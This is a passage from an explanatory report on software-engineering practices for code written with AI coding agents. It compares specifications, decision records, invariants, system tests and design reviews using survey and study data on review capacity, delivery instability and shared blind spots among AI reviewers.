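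Reading only part of a specification can be sensible. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express what people want, while the rest is mostly background for the agent. But people may skip a sentence that matters. In a specification for the shop's queue, for example, "run the task again, up to three times" would look like background.

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) shows how little thought can go into a specification under a deadline. Each of 18 pairs of students in a university course had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents, and had to write a specification for each part before its code. Agents wrote 69% of the 277 specifications, sometimes from prompts of only a few words. One in seven specifications entered the repository together with the code it described, and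 one team rewrote its project's history to make its specifications look older than they were.

Only 39% of the lines the students' projects added can be traced to a specification. The size target was artificial, and only 12% of the students who answered a survey had often written specifications for agents before, so experienced developers may do better. Still, a dated specification file is poor evidence that anyone thought about the design.

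Reading also competes for time with other work that AI tools create. ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* reports on a survey by the software company Atlassian in which half of the developers said they spent at least four hours a week managing AI output. That is at least a tenth of a 40-hour week, and reading decision records and joining design reviews take additional time.

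### How far review capacity stretches

He et al. give the most detailed account of what happens when there is more code than reviewers can handle. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at their company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached that goal, and AI had written about 90% of its pull requests.

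The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to have:

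| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number merged or closed without any human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which may be close to the limit of what people can do alongside their own work. Automatic AI review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

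The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly flat, as did the share that the company merged. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. These measures would also have missed the refund flaw, because nobody has a reason to undo Change 3 until the provider's reply goes missing. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see a smaller rise in volume.

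*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review of AI-written changes in open-source AI research repositories too. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active people may account for it.

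These numbers are a reason to prefer practices that need little attention after the first day. A developer writes an import rule or a database constraint once, and it checks 310 changes as easily as 100. Someone has to read specifications and decision records each time they are relevant, and design reviews take time from the senior people who also review the code.

### What the DORA surveys add

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for over a decade. Its 2025 survey, unlike the previous year's, found that teams using more AI delivered more software. But according to the report, AI adoption is also "currently associated with increasing instability" (quoted in RedMonk, 2025), which broadly means that more releases fail or need rework. These associations are based on self-reported data, and teams that adopt AI quickly may also rush their releases.

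Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weaknesses exposed by a larger number of changes, and says strong automated testing and fast feedback protect against it. It also reports that teams with systems made of loosely connected parts benefited from AI, while those with tightly connected systems saw little or no benefit. Both points fit the case for system tests and for keeping a program's structure in order, although the survey did not test either practice.

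A 2026 DORA report on return on investment suggests the same, though the figures here are second-hand, from the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). According to the post, the report's model assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. If the team also doubles its changes from 100 to 200 a month, monthly failures rise from 5 to 12.

The same post reports that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. If both figures were for the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but the post says that AI increased output. The figures presumably come from different samples or averages, and neither is safe to quote as the effect of AI.

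### Who pays and who gains

Writing ADR 4 during Change 1 would have taken the developer ten minutes and helped whoever moved refunds onto the queue, perhaps months later. Agarwal and colleagues see the same pattern in specifications, where the author does the work and later teammates and agents benefit. They suggest this may be why some individuals kept writing specifications while their teams resisted.

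Most of the interviewees who met resistance had introduced specifications to their teams themselves. "You need the whole team to switch," one said. Colleagues disliked setting up new tools and working from the command line, and some worried about agents taking over parts of their jobs. Colleagues also resisted where the organisation had officially adopted the practice. One interviewee whose team already wrote formal requirements before coding did not report any resistance.

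A solo developer has less of this problem because the same person does the work and benefits from it. In a larger team, a manager can at least count the writing as part of the task and record how much rework follows, so that colleagues can see the benefit if there is one. Agarwal and colleagues recommend running a trial within the team's existing process and naming the people expected to read the specifications.

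### When developers skip the practices

Most practitioners in the study skipped specifications for small changes, bug fixes, one-off scripts and prototypes, and wrote them mainly for large new features. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the 266 repositories describe new features. One Reddit user said of using a specification framework for smaller changes, "It's too verbose and produces too much overhead and documentation." Urgent repairs also went ahead without a specification because there was no time to write one.

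These are reasonable ways to save effort. Developers throw most prototypes away, and some interviewees built one precisely to find out what they wanted before specifying it. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its consequences. Change 3 was only a few lines long, and most of the interviewees who explained how they decide would probably have skipped the specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues note that no interviewee described a team-wide rule, so each developer set their own threshold.

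Some practitioners decided by risk instead, and one said that the cost of failure determines how rigorous the specification must be. A team can turn this into a short list of things that always call for more care. For the shop, the list could be:

- anything that moves money
- anything that deletes or exposes customers' data
- anything that adds a new kind of task to the queue
- anything that changes a rule other parts rely on, such as the session limit

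Suppose the shop makes 80 changes a week and a brief specification takes 15 minutes to write. Specifying every change would take 20 hours. If the list covers eight of them, including Change 3, specifying those would take two hours. The list will miss some dangerous changes because somebody has to foresee the categories, but automatic tests and import rules still run on the other 72 with almost no extra effort.

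When a repair is urgent, the developer can fix the fault first, then write the missing test and correct the specification the next day. If the specification isn't corrected, the next agent may follow it and undo the repair. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that tools should detect changes made without a specification and draft the specification update for a person to confirm.

### The five practices compared

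| Practice | Flaw it catches | Flaw it misses | When the cost falls | What the team must maintain | Evidence with AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification first | Conflicting requirements, misunderstood requests | Rules nobody thought of, tangled structure | Before the code, and whenever the behaviour changes | The specification of current behaviour | Moderate for small programs, little for whole-system flaws |
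| Decision records | Changes that contradict an earlier decision | Decisions nobody noticed, records nobody reads | A few minutes per decision | The status of old records and the pointers to them | Weak, and mostly about context files |
| Invariants | Forbidden states and dependencies | Unstated rules, or rules about the wrong quantity | Mostly when somebody works out the rule | The rules, their exceptions and the test generators | Moderate for finding bugs in existing programs, little for systems of several parts |
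| System tests | Faults between parts, in the situations tested | Untested situations, poor structure | When somebody writes the test, then at every run and false alarm | The tests, fakes and test data | Moderate, from a few large projects without comparison groups |
| Design review | Structural erosion, unsafe use of shared parts | Scenarios nobody raises, faults added since the last review | In blocks, every few weeks or months | A list of parts and scenarios, and of repairs still to do | Weak: researchers have measured erosion but not the benefit of reviews |

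Different practices catch different flaws. An import rule can catch every forbidden import but no double refunds, so a team that wants protection from both needs at least two practices. Some practices do overlap. A specification, an invariant, an end-to-end test or a design review could each have caught the repeated refund, but only if somebody had asked what happens when the provider's reply goes missing. If the same person or agent prepares all four and never thinks of that question, the shop does four times the work and still misses the flaw.

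### Three checks with the same blind spot

Suppose a team uses three checks that each catch 60% of whole-system flaws. If the checks fail independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the flaws.

Now suppose that 20 of every 100 flaws come from a misunderstanding that all three checks share, such as counting the shop's 30-day return period from the order instead of from delivery. None of the checks catches those 20. To catch 60 overall, each must catch 60 of the other 80, or 75%. The chance that all three miss one of those 80 is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, which adds 1.25 missed flaws. Together the checks miss 21.25 flaws in 100, more than three times as many as before, although each check still catches 60 on its own.

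The same method shows what happens when the team adds or replaces a check:

| Checks, each catching 60% | Flaws missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| One | 40.0 |
| Three that share the misunderstanding | 21.3 |
| Four that share it | 20.3 |
| Two that share it and one that is independent | 10.0 |
| Three that are fully independent | 6.4 |

Adding a strong fourth check that shares the misunderstanding catches only about one more flaw. Replacing one of the three checks with an independent one more than halves the number missed. Even a weak independent check helps more than the strong fourth check. If the team keeps its three checks and adds one that catches only 10% of the flaws that reach it, regardless of their cause, the number missed falls to 19.1.

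The 20% is invented, and nobody has measured the real share for whole-system flaws. One of Zietsman's experiments offers a rough comparison. Claude and OpenAI's Codex each reviewed five functions five times, and both caught the planted bug in the same three functions every time, a rate of 60%. Two independent reviewers with that rate would both miss 16% of bugs, but Claude and Codex missed the same 40%. Neither adding the second tool nor repeating the review caught any more bugs.

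Google's Gemini, added as a third reviewer, caught the aircraft fuel bug that Claude and Codex had missed, but all three missed the medical coding bug. Two reviewers who each miss two of five functions would miss the same two by chance one time in ten. The result is a reason to be suspicious of agreement between models, but not a basis for estimating how often they share a mistake.

### Who should write the criteria, the code and the tests

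Adding independent sources of knowledge therefore helps more than adding documents. The shop can let an agent write nearly all of the text and code, as long as a person who knows how the business should work supplies the acceptance criteria, preferably with a few worked examples.

A different agent, or at least a fresh session, should then write the tests from the criteria before seeing the code. An agent that has seen the code may copy the program's behaviour into the expected results. One interviewee insisted that an agent must never review its own implementation. A fresh session of the same model isn't influenced by the earlier conversation, but it could still misread an ambiguous sentence in the criteria the same way. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by language models had closely clustered errors, while people's errors varied widely. It is therefore better to use a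 different model, and better still to have a person write a few of the tests.

Most interviewees who set or checked acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. That could mean these practices work, but the interviewees may also have had simpler projects or missed their mistakes.

The owner is an independent check on only some flaws. Someone who runs a shop knows whether refunds should be in cash or store credit, but may never have thought about a lost reply from a payment provider. To catch failures like that, which neither the owner nor the agent asked about, the shop needs a developer from outside the project or a standard list of what can go wrong between two parts of a system.
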